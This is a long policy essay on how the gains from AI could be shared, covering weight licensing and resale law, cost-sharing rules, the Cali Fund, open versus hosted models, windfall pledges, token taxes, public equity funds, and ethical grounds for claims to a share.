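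Teece counted what the companies spent on transferring the knowledge, excluding royalties and the equipment itself. He included early technical discussions, engineers' time adapting and explaining the design, research staff's time solving unexpected problems, training, and the extra costs of the start-up period before the plant worked as intended. These costs averaged 19% of a project's total cost and ranged from 2% to 59%. Transfers tended to be cheaper when the company had already installed the technology elsewhere and when the recipient had manufacturing experience.

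His percentages may not fit AI because a language model, unlike a chemical plant, can help an engineer write the code to run it. The pattern in his results probably still holds, though. A university that already runs several models can add another in an afternoon, while a ministry with no such staff may need months of outside help. A recipient can also use the weights to run and adapt a model without learning how its developer chose the data or fixed a failing training run, which it would need to know to build the next model.

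### A licence is not ownership

A recipient with the file, the chips and the engineers may still not own its copy of the file as it owns the chips. Someone who buys a printed book can resell it because the publisher's control over that copy ends with the first sale. European lawyers call this exhaustion of the distribution right, and Americans call it the first-sale doctrine. The rule suits books because the seller no longer has the book afterwards. Weil's *Second Circuit Shuts Down Resale of Digital Music Files* explains that passing on a file means making a new copy somewhere else, and first-sale rights do not cover copying.

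The Court of Justice of the European Union considered the problem in *UsedSoft v Oracle* (2012). Oracle sold licences for its database software in blocks of at least 25 users, so a company with 27 users had to buy two. The licences had no time limit, but Oracle's terms said they could not be transferred. UsedSoft, a German company, bought licences that Oracle's customers did not need and resold them. Most of its buyers downloaded the program from Oracle's website. Oracle sued and won in Munich, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice referred the dispute to the European court.

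The court decided that a customer who pays a fee for a copy and a permanent right to use it has bought that copy, whatever the licence calls the deal, so Oracle could not forbid resale. The court's press release, *An author of software cannot oppose the resale of his ‘used’ licences* (2012), sets out two conditions. The seller must make its own copy unusable, and it may not split a licence to sell the part it does not need, so a company with a 25-user licence and 20 users cannot sell the five spare places.

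Under these conditions, the law treats a file like a single physical object, which only one owner can have at a time and which must be transferred whole. The conditions depend on sellers deleting their copies, which is hard to check.

ReDigi, an American company that ran an online market for second-hand music files, tried to solve this problem with engineering. The National Law Review's *Second Circuit* describes how its system broke a song into packets and reassembled them first on ReDigi's server and later on the buyer's computer. ReDigi said that the whole song never existed in usable form in two places at once. Capitol Records and other music companies sued, and in 2018 a federal appeals court in New York ruled for them, holding that a resale through ReDigi still made at least one unauthorised copy (Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center, *Capitol Records, LLC v. ReDigi Inc*). The trial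 court had already entered an agreed judgment of $3.5 million against the company and ordered it to stop, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of *Capitol Records, LLC v. ReDigi Inc*.

ReDigi arguably did more than UsedSoft to ensure that only one person had the file, but still lost its case. The cases involved different laws and different kinds of work, so they do not flatly contradict each other. But a donor cannot assume that a right to resell software in Germany has an equivalent for digital files in the United States.

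Neither court considered model weights, and it is unsettled whether copyright protects them, since a training algorithm sets the numbers rather than a human author. In practice, developers rely on licence terms. Meta's licence for Llama 2, for example, requires any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. The European ruling would be of little help to someone who received weights for free, because it depends on the customer having paid for the copy. It also would not help people who use a hosted model, because EU copyright law treats online services separately and these users have no copy to resell. A government that accepts weights as a gift should therefore check whether the licence is permanent and whether it allows changes to the model and onward sharing with hospitals and local firms.

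### What is fair when nobody has to go without?

Scarcity is the usual reason for leaving somebody out. If there are ten doses of a medicine and twelve patients, two must go without, and people argue about which two. Scarcity is no reason to withhold a file, because giving someone a copy leaves no one else with less. It can still justify limits on hosted access, since each user takes up some of the chips' limited capacity. The two remaining reasons for withholding a file are that the recipient may be dangerous and that the developer may need to charge for copies to have an incentive to build the next model. Where neither applies, excluding someone benefits no one, and the only thing left to divide is the cost.

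Economists have worked out several ways to divide the cost of a shared model. Suppose two countries jointly build a model for $12 million, and both can use all ten of its services, such as translation and crop forecasting. Country A values each service at $3 million and country B at $1 million. One way to measure how well a country does is to find the number of free services that would be just as good for it as all ten at the price it pays. If it pays *t* and values each service at *v*, that number is 10 − *t*/*v*. When A pays $9 million and B pays $3 million, the number is seven for both.

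Moulin (1987) proposed this kind of division in *Egalitarian-Equivalent Cost Sharing of a Public Good*. His method finds the largest quantity of the good for which every member can be made as well off as if it received that quantity for free. Here that quantity is seven services. No group of members can do better by leaving and building the good on its own. Country A, for instance, gains $21 million under this division, but would gain only $18 million if it paid the whole $12 million itself.

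Maniquet and Sprumont (2004), in *Fair Production and Allocation of an Excludable Nonrival Good*, reached the same measure of welfare from a different starting point. They propose a condition called Free Lunch Aversion: if two people use equal amounts of a non-rival good, but one pays towards it and the other is paid, narrowing that gap makes the arrangement better. The condition does not object to people using the good for free. Together with two more standard conditions, it leads to a form of egalitarianism that compares people by how much of the good, provided free, each would find as good as what they actually receive.

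A later paper, Maniquet and Sprumont's *Welfare egalitarianism in non-rival environments* (2005), considers limits on how well or badly anyone should do. Nobody should be worse off than if she had to use the technology alone, and nobody should be better off than if everyone shared her preferences. If countries A and B both valued the services as B does, each would pay $6 million and B would gain $4 million, so that is the most B should gain. Under the earlier division, B gains $7 million. Only equal payments of $6 million keep both countries within their limits, so B's payment doubles.

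Both sets of conditions sound mild, but they lead to different answers about whether the country that gets less out of the model should pay less for it. The first division seems better for benefit sharing. A poor country may put a low money value on a service its people badly need because it has little money, and equal payments would ignore this. But the theory assumes that the participants own the technology in common, which fits a publicly funded model better than a company's frontier system.

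Basing payments on value is also awkward, because countries would have a reason to understate how much they want the model. Massó, Nicolò and colleagues (2015), in *On cost sharing in the provision of a binary and excludable public good*, study a method that avoids this. Under it, the largest group whose members are all willing to pay an equal share of the cost pays that share, and everyone else is excluded. Suppose a model again costs $12 million and three countries value it at $10 million, $7 million and $2 million. An equal three-way split would charge each country $4 million, which is more than the third is willing to pay. The other two therefore pay $6 million each, and the third gets nothing, although including it would have added nothing to the cost.

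The threat of exclusion gives the richer members a reason to be honest, since a country that pretends not to want the model may lose access to it. But the poorest country is left without the model. Massó and colleagues also find that with more than two participants, this method is not generally the least wasteful of its type. If a donor covers the poorest country's share, everyone can use the model and the others still have a reason to tell the truth, provided that the donor judges poverty by income figures and not by what governments say they would pay.

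### When genes became files

Countries have already tried to share the benefits of a physical good that turned into data. Under the Convention on Biological Diversity, in force since 1993, countries and communities that conserve plants, animals and microbes should share in the benefits of the genetic material these contain. The Nagoya Protocol, in force since 2014, requires collectors of physical samples to get permission and agree on how to share any benefits. This can work for a plant in a forest because someone has to go there to collect it, and the government can refuse permission.

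Scientists can now read a plant's DNA and put the sequence in a public database, where a drug company can download it without touching the plant. Countries had built their rules around the physical material, according to El Espectador's *COP17*. Asianet Newsable's *Global Biodiversity Fund Still Awaits Corporate Payments* reports that the three main linked databases record 34 million downloads a year, and that only 16% of sequences come with a country of origin. No one could trace each download to a product and send the right share of the profit to the country the sequence came from.

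In 2024 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity created the Cali Fund, which leaves databases of genetic sequences open and asks companies that make money from the data to pay according to their size. Under the convention's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2024), a company should contribute if it exceeds at least two of three thresholds, averaged over three years: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. The indicative rate is 1% of profits or 0.1% of revenue. Public databases, academic institutions and companies that don't use the data are not expected to pay. The listed sectors include drugs, cosmetics, plant breeding, and AI services related to gene sequences.

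A company that pays gets a certificate for the year and is not expected to share any more money from this data under the scheme. At least half of the fund should support Indigenous peoples and local communities, where national law allows. Countries' shares are to depend on how much biodiversity they have, where the sequenced material came from, and what help they need to conserve nature and use the data. The second criterion, which rewards contribution, will be harder to apply than the third, which responds to need, because most sequences have no recorded origin.

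Contributions are voluntary, and hardly any company has made one. The UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Consolidated Annual Financial Report* (2026) shows only one deposit by the end of 2025, $1,000 from the British firm TierraViva AI. The fund had paid nothing out by then. By 10 November 2026 it had received $10,588 from five small companies. Its designers had mentioned $1 billion a year. A drug company with $10 billion in revenue, paying 0.1%, would contribute $10 million, more than 900 times what the fund had received.

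The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* reports that, before they contribute, the companies want safeguards on how the fund spends the money and assurance that national governments will accept the certificates, so that they do not pay twice. The drug industry's international federation blames the design of the scheme and denies any lack of commitment to biodiversity. Juliette Landry of IDDRI, a French think tank, says a company may ask why it should pay when its competitors do not. An adviser at another organisation said that no country had a law encouraging contributions or was discussing one.

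Governments did little to change this at their summit in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. According to Miljö & Utveckling's *Cop17*, they confirmed the recommended rates but left other rules for further negotiation. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) describes the fund as nearly empty and reports that the next summit will be in Quito in 2028.

The idea behind the fund still seems sound despite its poor receipts. Money from the use of a gene sequence can be divided even though the sequence itself cannot be divided or recalled, and collecting that money does not require closing the databases. A study from the London School of Economics identified 21,690 companies that might owe something and estimated that full payment at the suggested rates would bring in about $3.65 billion a year. A more cautious estimate, allowing for uneven participation and use, was $929 million. No government has yet made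 payment compulsory, so the results so far are better evidence about voluntary payment than about the formula.

A similar charge could apply to companies that profit from open-weight models. The politics would differ, because the countries that supplied the genetic material are often poor and have a claim to the money as contributors, while the developers of leading models are mostly rich. The charge would make sense only if the money went to people with another claim to it, such as need.

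### Open weights or hosted access

Advocates of open weights mainly cite independence. In *Openness in AI development*, written for the digital rights group Access Now, Giandana Gigena (2026) presents openness as a way to give people more say over AI in the long term. Sadki considers a country sovereign if it can choose a model, judge it and leave it. A ministry that has the weights can move the same model from its hosting company to somewhere else. It can also keep running a version that works after the developer stops supporting it.

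Their other arguments concern adaptation and price. The Hindustan Times editorial on China's offer to the BRICS+ countries says that the languages, public services and research needs of poorer countries are not commercial priorities for a few Californian firms. Local engineers who have the weights can train the model further on their own texts, in a language the developer ignored, without sending private records abroad. Any cloud company can offer an open-weight model, so hosts have to compete on price. When only the developer may offer a model, it competes only with different models, which may not do the job as well.

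Developers who prefer hosted access emphasize the control it gives them, including the power to correct a fault for every user on the same day. Anthropic was able to add a classifier against the Amazon researchers' technique because it hosted Fable 5 itself. If Fable 5 had been an open-weight model, the technique would have kept working on every copy already downloaded, and users could have removed the safeguards. Some supporters of openness share this concern. In its foreword to the report by Stinckwich and colleagues, the Asian Development Bank warns that requiring developers to release all training data and weights could lead to misuse and work against the public interest.

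Hosted access also helps poor users, which its critics tend to overlook. Someone with a cheap phone and an internet connection can use a trillion-parameter model today without anyone in her country buying eight B200 GPUs. Open weights help her only if someone nearby, or a cloud company abroad, runs the model for her. If a company abroad runs it, she still depends on a foreign server, though she can at least choose which one.

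The two sides are partly arguing about the consequences of nobody being able to take back a released model. A health ministry can keep using the model if policy changes in Washington, but so can a criminal if the developer changes its policy. No licence can secure the ministry's access without also securing the criminal's.

The better choice therefore depends on how much harm the model could do. A country rarely needs the most capable system for translation, crop forecasts or advice to health workers, and a weaker one gives criminals little that they cannot already get. Open weights are then better, ideally with some computing time to run them. Hosted access is safer for a model as good at finding software flaws as Mythos 5, because a leak of its weights could not be undone. A developer could also host such a model first and release the weights a year or two later, once defenders had repaired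 the flaws it could find. Recipients would have to trust the developer to keep that promise, unless an independent body held a copy of the weights with instructions to publish them on an agreed date.

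## How can productivity gains be shared?

A country can gain from an AI model without having its weights or the chips to run it. Local firms that use the model over the internet become more productive if they need less labour for the same output. This gain reaches people indirectly, through lower prices, higher wages, profits, taxes and shares in ownership. A government can direct only some of these to recipients it chooses.

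### Where a saving of $40 goes

Suppose a customs broker in Ghana charges exporters $100 per shipment to prepare their papers, and an AI system cuts its labour cost per shipment by $40. The broker pays $6 of the saving to a Californian AI company for the service. Competition from other brokers forces it to lower its price by $25, and it raises its remaining clerks' pay by $5 per shipment. That leaves $4 of extra profit, of which the Ghanaian government takes $1 in tax.

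Most of the saving goes to exporters, and those who ship the most get the most, whether or not they need it. The pay rise goes to clerks who kept their jobs. Part of the $40 is the wages once paid to clerks who lost their jobs, and the country gains the full amount only once those clerks find other useful work.

The government can spend its $1 on anyone, including those clerks. It could direct more of the gain if it taxed profits more heavily or owned shares in the broker. It has much less control over the $25, since a price cut goes to whoever buys.

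### How much do innovators keep?

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated what share of a new technology's value its innovators keep as extra profit, using data on US nonfarm businesses from 1948 to 2001. Innovators at first kept about 7% of the value they created, and competition reduced that share by about a fifth each year. Over the life of an innovation they kept about 2.2%, and most of the rest went to consumers. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), he added estimates for major industries and again found that the innovators' share was tiny.

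If AI follows this pattern, profits are a small target for anyone who wants to share the gains. A fund that owned 5% of every AI developer would have a claim on about 0.1% of the value they create, and a fund that owned half would have a claim on 1.1%. (The shares would also earn the ordinary return on capital, which Nordhaus left out.)

AI may fit this pattern, since token prices have fallen quickly and users can switch to open-weight models. But his figure is an average over five decades of mostly modest innovations, and few companies can afford to train a frontier system. A developer could also keep its best system private and use it to design drugs or trade shares, and it would then capture far more than 2% of the value. The estimate seems reasonable for chatbots and coding tools on general sale, but much less so for systems that developers reserve for their own use.

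### A pledge of future profits

Under the Windfall Clause, proposed in 2020, an AI company would legally commit in advance to give away part of its profits above a very high threshold. The commitment would take effect only if the company became far richer than any company is today. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, gives the example of a single company generating 1% of world GDP, now about $1.2 trillion a year.

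The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that published the proposal, considered such a windfall unlikely but not implausible. It hoped the money would limit any rise in inequality and compensate people who lost their jobs through no fault of their own. It also wanted to give developers a concrete way to show that they were working for the common good. Companies might accept the clause more readily than a tax, because the promise costs them little when they are unlikely to have to pay.

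Suppose a company pledges 20% of its profits above the threshold of 1% of world GDP, and then earns 1.5%. It would owe 0.1% of world GDP, which is about $120 billion, or a little under $15 per person. But if four companies earned 0.9% each, none would owe anything, even though their combined profits would be 3.6% of world GDP. The clause would also pay nothing if AI transformed the economy but competition passed nearly all the gains on to consumers, as Nordhaus's estimate suggests it might.

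Another weakness of the clause is that signing it is voluntary. In *Collective ownership of AI*, Furendal (2024) expects it to remain an empty promise, since companies such as OpenAI have retreated from their earlier ideals.

The Windfall Trust is a later proposal for an institution to hold the money. Its assets would belong to all of humanity, and everyone born would be entitled to a share. Yelizarova's *Windfall Trust* describes a basic income that would go to the poorest people first and set an income floor that rises over time. The proposal therefore combines equal ownership with priority for the worst off. Unlike the original clause, the trust might not have to wait for a trillion-dollar profit, because donors could seed it with a small part of the wealth that AI is already producing.

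### A tax on tokens

Governments can tax the use of AI instead of relying on companies to share their gains voluntarily. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, argue for research on a token tax, a surcharge on the tokens a model processes for its users. With a tax of 10%, a company that bills a customer $1 for tokens would pay the government 10 cents. Small companies would be exempt. The government would collect the tax where the customer is, so a company could not avoid it by moving its servers to a tax haven.

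Checking a developer's tax bill is difficult because only the developer sees everything its model generates, including hidden reasoning. Irwin and colleagues propose three stages of audit. First, the cloud company that runs the model would check the developer's token count against its own records. If that failed, the tax office would charge a standard amount based on average use of that type of model, much as Norway has used standard prices to tax oil. As a last resort, outside auditors would inspect how the model generates its answers. Researchers have not yet solved the technical problems in the first two stages, so for now an enforceable tax would need the third, which companies are likely to resist because it exposes their trade secrets.

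A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines bills nobody for its use, so it would escape the tax entirely. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips and monitoring built into the hardware, but neither is close to existing. The tax could also raise prices for the users least able to pay. Speakers of some languages would pay more for the same sentence because models split those languages into more tokens, and the tax office would need to set different standard amounts for each language to correct for this.

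The larger difficulty is that the tax would exempt services that one business sells to another. Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption, to avoid discouraging investment. A household's chatbot subscription would therefore be taxed, but the Ghanaian broker's $6 would not, even though it pays for the kind of automation that puts clerks out of work. There is a sound economic argument for taxing consumption and leaving production alone, but a token tax designed this way would reach only a small part of the gain. An ordinary sales tax on everything households buy would reach more of it, since it also covers products that firms make with AI.

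### Public funds that own shares

A company that has not yet made large profits can still hand over shares. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly first raised the idea of a government stake in the company in 2025. RTTNews' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Proposes 5% Equity Stake* (2026) reports that in April 2026 OpenAI suggested a public fund that would invest in AI developers and infrastructure and pay the returns directly to US citizens.

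In June Senator Bernie Sanders went much further, proposing a one-time 50% tax on the shares of AI companies, payable in those shares. Leddy, in *Sanders Calls for Tax on Systemically Important AI Activity Payable in Equity*, quotes his argument that AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge. According to the *American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary*, the tax would apply to companies with at least $200 million a year in receipts from AI services, data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. They would have to pay within 90 days. The sovereign wealth fund would get voting rights and board seats, and Americans would get annual payments.

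By July OpenAI was reportedly discussing giving 5% of its shares to a fund like Alaska's, with other leading AI companies doing the same. *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026) values OpenAI's stake at about $42.6 billion and notes that a deal might need an act of Congress. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) report in *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public* that in October Anthropic pledged 5% of its own shares to a public benefit fund.

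These sums are large for a company but small when divided among a country's residents. If OpenAI's $42.6 billion earned 4% a year, it would pay each American about $5 annually. A stake of half the company would pay about $50. Alaska's fund, built up from oil and mining revenue, pays each resident around $1,000 a year. A fund that paid every American that much would need about $8.5 trillion at the same 4% return, ten times what investors thought OpenAI was worth. AI companies may become far more valuable, and a fund that owned shares would benefit if they did. They may also fail, which would leave those shares worth very little.

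Owning shares also changes a government's incentives. The British magazine Prospect argues that a state with hundreds of billions of dollars in AI companies would hesitate to regulate them, and that giving up a 5% stake might be a good deal for OpenAI if it got lighter rules in return. The Decoder raises the worry that a government shareholder would use taxpayers' money to rescue a failing company. Both risks seem serious, and larger if the government owns half the industry than if it owns 5%. Having an independent fund with no say in regulation hold the shares would reduce both risks.

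Hornstein, in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds*, reports that large public pension plans are likely to gain from AI shares long before any national fund exists. The beneficiaries would be public employees and pensioners, though nobody chose them as the people who should share in these gains.

### Why own when you can tax?

A government could raise the same money by taxing profits, but Furendal gives two reasons why it might still prefer some form of collective ownership. Besides citizens' funds, this could mean a publicly funded research project, a public AI service at a fixed price, employee ownership or outright nationalisation.

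The first is political. Many people see a tax as the government taking what belongs to someone else, but a dividend as a payment to the rightful owner. Furendal supports this by describing training data as a digital commons. One person's data is worth almost nothing alone, and most people who sell theirs through specialised companies earn $5 to $15 a month. The value comes from combining everyone's data, and AI companies have taken this shared resource into private use. A critic might reply that data is non-rival, since a company that copies the internet leaves it there for others. Furendal answers that the first companies got the data when it was uniquely cheap, before AI-generated text began to fill the internet and undermine publishers who had paid people to write. As Furendal accepts, the argument shows only that the public deserves compensation. A basic income funded by a tax could provide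 it.

The second reason is control, for which taxes are a weaker substitute. If a few companies become powerful enough to shape the laws that bind them, they can also weaken a tax. Voting shares would give the public a say in what the companies build. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* values the Sanders plan partly because the plan's board members could block harmful decisions. Furendal finds control the strongest case for collective ownership. But this case concerns power more than income, and a fund without votes would give the public no control.

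### How capable would AI have to be?

All these instruments aim to raise money from AI, and Nayebi (2025), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, asks how productive AI would have to become before they could pay for a large transfer to everyone. The model divides the economy into tasks that machines can do and tasks that need people. The transfer is affordable when AI's productivity on the automatable tasks reaches a threshold, γ*:

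γ* = [ (B/Y) ÷ ( Θ × (1 − c) × α^(1−ρ) × A^ρ × κ^ρ ) ]^σ

| Term | Meaning | US value |
|---|---|---|
| B/Y | Cost of the transfer as a share of GDP | 0.11 |
| Θ | Share of AI's capital income that the public captures, through taxes, ownership or other claims | 0.145 |
| c | Share of that income used up by computing, safety and compliance costs | 0.60 |
| α | Share of tasks that machines can do | 0.42 |
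| σ | How easily the output of one task can replace that of another | 0.66 |
| ρ | (σ − 1)/σ | −0.52 |
| A | General efficiency of the economy | 1.07 |
| κ | Capital stock divided by annual GDP | 3.3 |

The transfer is $12,000 a year for every adult, an amount Nayebi uses as a benchmark but does not recommend. The value of Θ is the effective US federal corporate tax rate, and c is a cautious guess based on outside estimates of OpenAI's costs.

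With these values, automated capital earns about 14% of GDP before AI improves it. Costs take 60% of that, and the government captures 14.5% of the rest, which comes to 0.8% of GDP. The transfer costs 11% of GDP, or about 13.5 times as much. In the model, revenue grows faster than productivity, so γ has to rise only to 5.6 times its old level to cover the transfer. If the government captured a third of the income, this threshold would fall to 3.2. Capturing all of it would lower the threshold to about 1.6, but the first increases in the government's share reduce it the most. Nayebi concludes that moderate public capture can replace a great deal of technical progress and that full nationalisation is unnecessary.

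The figure of 5.6 cannot be right, however, because it would require automated capital to earn more than the whole of GDP. After costs, a government taxing at the US rate receives 5.8% of what automated capital earns, so to collect 11% of GDP it would need those earnings to be about 190% of GDP. With costs at 60%, the government must capture at least 27.5% for any level of productivity to be enough. The tax rates Nayebi uses for Singapore, Sweden and Norway are also too low, while Japan's, at 29.7%, is just high enough. The figure of 3.2 for one-third capture is possible only if automated capital earns 83% of GDP, which would leave very little for wages.

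Because ρ is negative, raising γ in Nayebi's equation for output lowers total output unless the capital stock grows. γ therefore behaves more like a measure of capital's share of income than of how much AI can produce, so governments should not treat 3.2 as a target to watch for. Nayebi's broader point holds up better than the numbers and even becomes stronger, because a country with weak capture cannot make up for it by waiting for better AI.

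Competition creates a further difficulty, because breaking up an AI monopoly would lower prices for users but also shrink public revenue. A monopoly earns larger profits, so there is more to tax, which lowers the threshold in the model. Nayebi does not conclude that monopoly is good, since the model leaves out consumers' gains, innovation and dependence on a few suppliers. It also leaves out new kinds of work and companies' efforts to move profits abroad. The model also cannot show whether AI's gains should be shared, who should receive them, or whether cash is better than public services.

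### Cash or technology?

A donor can pay for technology or give cash, which lets recipients choose what to buy. Giving a clinic an AI service is as good as giving it the same amount in cash if it would have bought the service anyway, but cash is better if it would rather have a refrigerator for vaccines.

Giving away a technology can be better than giving cash when supplying it costs the giver much less than its price. Suppose a company sells a service for $10,000 a year and can supply one more clinic for $2,000. Giving the clinic the service costs the company the same as giving it $2,000 in cash. The service is the better gift if the clinic values it at more than $2,000, even if the clinic would never have paid $10,000. The same is true of software and other non-rival goods. The case is much weaker for chips, because the giver could sell them for the full price.

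Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept cash as one way to share the benefits of technology, but give three reasons why sharing the technology itself is also important. First, access to general-purpose technologies such as steam power, electricity and the internet has shaped what whole countries could achieve, and access to AI may do the same. Second, the way a technology becomes part of a country's institutions has a lasting effect on people's opportunities. Third, large transfers of money between countries are not happening, so some of the responsibility passes to those who can help in another way.

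The first two reasons show that technology matters, but not that donors should give it in kind. Countries grew rich with electricity after somebody paid for power stations, wiring and trained engineers, and cash can pay for those. Technology in kind has a clear advantage only when money cannot buy it. Even with enough money, a poor country could not have bought Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, because Anthropic was not selling it to the public. In-kind help can also build skills that a country would not otherwise pay for, since many firms benefit from trained engineers but no single firm wants to pay to train them.

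The third reason is the strongest, although it concerns politics more than technology. A company that refuses to give away $10 million may still provide access worth $10 million, because this costs it less and may win it customers. But owners can refuse to share technology as easily as governments refuse to send money. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also criticise foreign aid for its conditions and distortions. Mobile phones spread in poor countries with few of these problems, and they improved incomes and access to information. Hosted access to AI, however, comes with its own conditions, and a provider can withdraw it more easily than a donor can take back cash already given.

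On balance, donors should give technology when it is cheap for them to supply or impossible to buy, and cash otherwise. Many recipients will need both, since a free AI service is of little use to a clinic that cannot pay its electricity bill.

### Countries without an AI company

Of the $40 that the Ghanaian broker saves, $34 stays in Ghana if its customers are Ghanaian. The government can tax the broker's profits, its clerks' wages and what people buy with the money they save. It has much less ability to tax the $6 that goes to California. A country generally taxes a foreign company's profit only if the company has a real presence there, and an AI company can serve Ghana without an office or employees there. The company can also assign its software to a subsidiary in a tax haven and book the profit there.

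The situation is worse for a country that exports the work AI replaces. If the clerks had been preparing papers for European importers, Europe would have benefited from the price cut, while Ghana would still have lost the wages. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite a warning from the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz that automation could reverse the gains developing countries have made by joining the world economy.

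One of several possible remedies Nayebi mentions is a withholding tax. Ghana would require the broker to hold back part of its payment to the AI company and send it to the tax office. At 10%, that would be 60 cents of the $6. The tax is fairly simple to collect, but the AI company may raise its price to compensate, and then Ghanaian firms pay the tax.

Formulary allocation would divide a company's worldwide profit among countries by an agreed formula, regardless of where the company books it. If an AI company earned $10 billion and made 0.5% of its sales in Ghana, a formula based on sales would assign Ghana $50 million of the profit. A 25% tax on that share would raise $12.5 million. A formula based on staff and data centres would give Ghana almost nothing, so countries would argue mostly about the formula. A token tax would also raise money in the countries where people use AI, but only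 households would pay it if governments exempt businesses.

All three depend on the host country tolerating them. When European countries introduced taxes on digital services, the United States threatened them with tariffs. Irwin and colleagues suggest that groups of countries act together, as the EU did with its privacy and AI laws despite American opposition. Poorer countries have smaller markets, so a company could more easily stop serving them than pay. They would need to join a large group or persuade the EU to include them in its arrangements.

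An international fund would avoid the work of tracing profits. Yelizarova's *The Missing Institution* argues for a global dividend system, and Equal Right's *How an AI Commons Fund can deliver UBI for All* proposes extending the idea of the Sanders fund to the whole world. Nayebi argues that AI's value comes from workers, users, data and natural resources in many countries, and that the country that collects the tax does not have the only legitimate claim to it. But a global fund would need money from AI companies or the countries that host them, and the funds that OpenAI and Sanders proposed in 2026 would pay only Americans.

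## What makes one claim to a share stronger than another?

A fund that pays dividends only to Americans treats people elsewhere as having no claim to the gains from AI. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh offer five arguments that everyone has a claim. These arguments do not establish how much each person should get, and they support different answers because each depends on a different fact about the recipient. Some of the claims also end once a person reaches a certain level, and some cover only certain technologies.

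### Five grounds for a claim

Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, adopted in 1948, includes a right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits. Latin American delegates championed this right because they saw access to science as a precondition for economic development. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's first argument rests on a short list of human rights, anchored in basic needs such as food, health, shelter and schooling. They argue that a person has a claim to a technology if it is their only way, or the best practical way, to meet such a need. The allocation criterion is unmet basic need, so the claim lasts only until the need is met.

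This argument covers a medicine in an epidemic or a phone network after an earthquake. It does not yet cover most uses of AI, though it might cover forecasts of extreme weather. It could come to cover more, because what counts as a minimally decent life depends partly on the technology available at the time. If AI made much better health care cheap, people might come to have a right to that care, which would raise the limit of what they can claim.

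Beneficence, the duty to do good to others, supports a claim with no upper limit. One version comes from act consequentialism, the theory that everyone must do whatever has the best overall result. Many philosophers find this too demanding, so Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also offer a weaker principle, that someone who can do something extraordinarily good with little sacrifice ought to do it. On either version, a claim is stronger the more good the share would do, and the argument covers any technology that can do good. Even a comfortable person has a claim if she would benefit, though a poor person will often gain more.

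Critics can object that building a frontier system is expensive. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that the cost is small relative to the good the system could do. But a billion dollars is a lot to ask of anyone, even if the benefit is worth a trillion, and a principle that requires it is close to the one critics found too demanding. The weaker principle works better for a model that already exists, because the main cost of sharing its weights is lost sales.

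The third argument concerns luck. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times as likely to die before age five as a child born in a high-income country, and neither child did anything to cause this. Luck egalitarians hold that it is unfair for some people to be worse off than others through no fault of their own. The criterion is therefore unchosen disadvantage, and the argument covers all advanced technologies, since access to them can widen or narrow the gap between countries. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe this claim as uncapped because it continues after people have met their basic needs. However, it weakens as the gap narrows, and would disappear if birthplace made no difference to anyone's prospects. People who were born lucky also seem to have no claim under this argument, so it cannot show on its own that everyone has one.

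Inventors also inherit a great deal of knowledge. Einstein built on Newton, and computers run on binary logic that Leibniz and Boole worked out long before anyone could build a computer. Almost any modern technology draws on shared knowledge, and AI developers use it on an industrial scale. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh conclude that people who draw on this knowledge should add to it by publishing what they find or, where publication would be dangerous, by providing useful services. They also conclude that everyone who helps to sustain research today should get something back, including teachers, transport workers, taxpayers and the miners who dig up rare minerals. The criterion is contribution, so the size of a person's claim depends on what she put in, and the claim does not end when she has enough.

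It is less clear what a fisherman on a remote island has contributed to AI. One answer is that the earth's resources belong to everyone, which would entitle him to a return on the minerals in the chips. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also suggest sharing with everybody because no one can measure each person's contribution. This second answer is weak, because not knowing how much each miner contributed may be a good reason to pay all miners the same, but it is no evidence that the fisherman contributed anything. His claim is stronger if it rests on need or luck.

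The last argument is about the rules of the world economy. Trade agreements, property laws and sanctions shape the whole lives of people who never agreed to them, so the system needs to be just to everyone who lives under it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think it is unjust. They point to trade rules that protect industries in rich countries and rules that let whoever holds power in a country sell its natural resources. Those who profit from the system, or who have the power to correct its effects, should use technology to correct them. The criterion is disadvantage under unjust institutions, so the claim would end if the institutions became just. The claim covers any technology that strongly affects people's economic prospects, no matter who made it or how.

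Philosophers disagree about what just institutions would require. Simon Caney and Charles Beitz would apply the same principles to the world as to a single country, including Rawls's rule that inequalities must benefit the worst off. Others, such as Joshua Cohen, Charles Sabel and David Miller, defend weaker principles between countries, which may guarantee only a minimum.

### Dividing 120 units

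Each criterion leads to a distributive rule. Basic need leads to a guaranteed minimum, and contribution leads to shares in proportion to what each party contributed. Beneficence, at least in its consequentialist form, leads to maximizing the total benefit. The argument from luck leads to equality or to priority for the worst off, and so does the argument from institutions, unless justice between countries requires only a minimum.

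Suppose three groups of equal size are at levels 10, 40 and 100 on some scale of how well off people are, leaving aside how to measure this. A donor has 120 units to divide. Assume each unit raises the group that gets it by one level, although in practice the same good helps some people more than others. The groups contributed to the technology in the ratio 1 to 2 to 9.

| Rule | Group at 10 gets | Group at 40 gets | Group at 100 gets | Levels afterwards |
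|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 40 | 40 | 40 | 50, 80, 140 |
| Priority to the worst off | 75 | 45 | 0 | 85, 85, 100 |
| Guaranteed minimum of 60 | 50 | 20 | 0 | 60, 60, 100, with 50 units undecided |
| Proportion to contribution | 10 | 20 | 90 | 20, 60, 190 |
| Greatest total benefit | Any amount | Any amount | Any amount | Any levels that add up to 270 |

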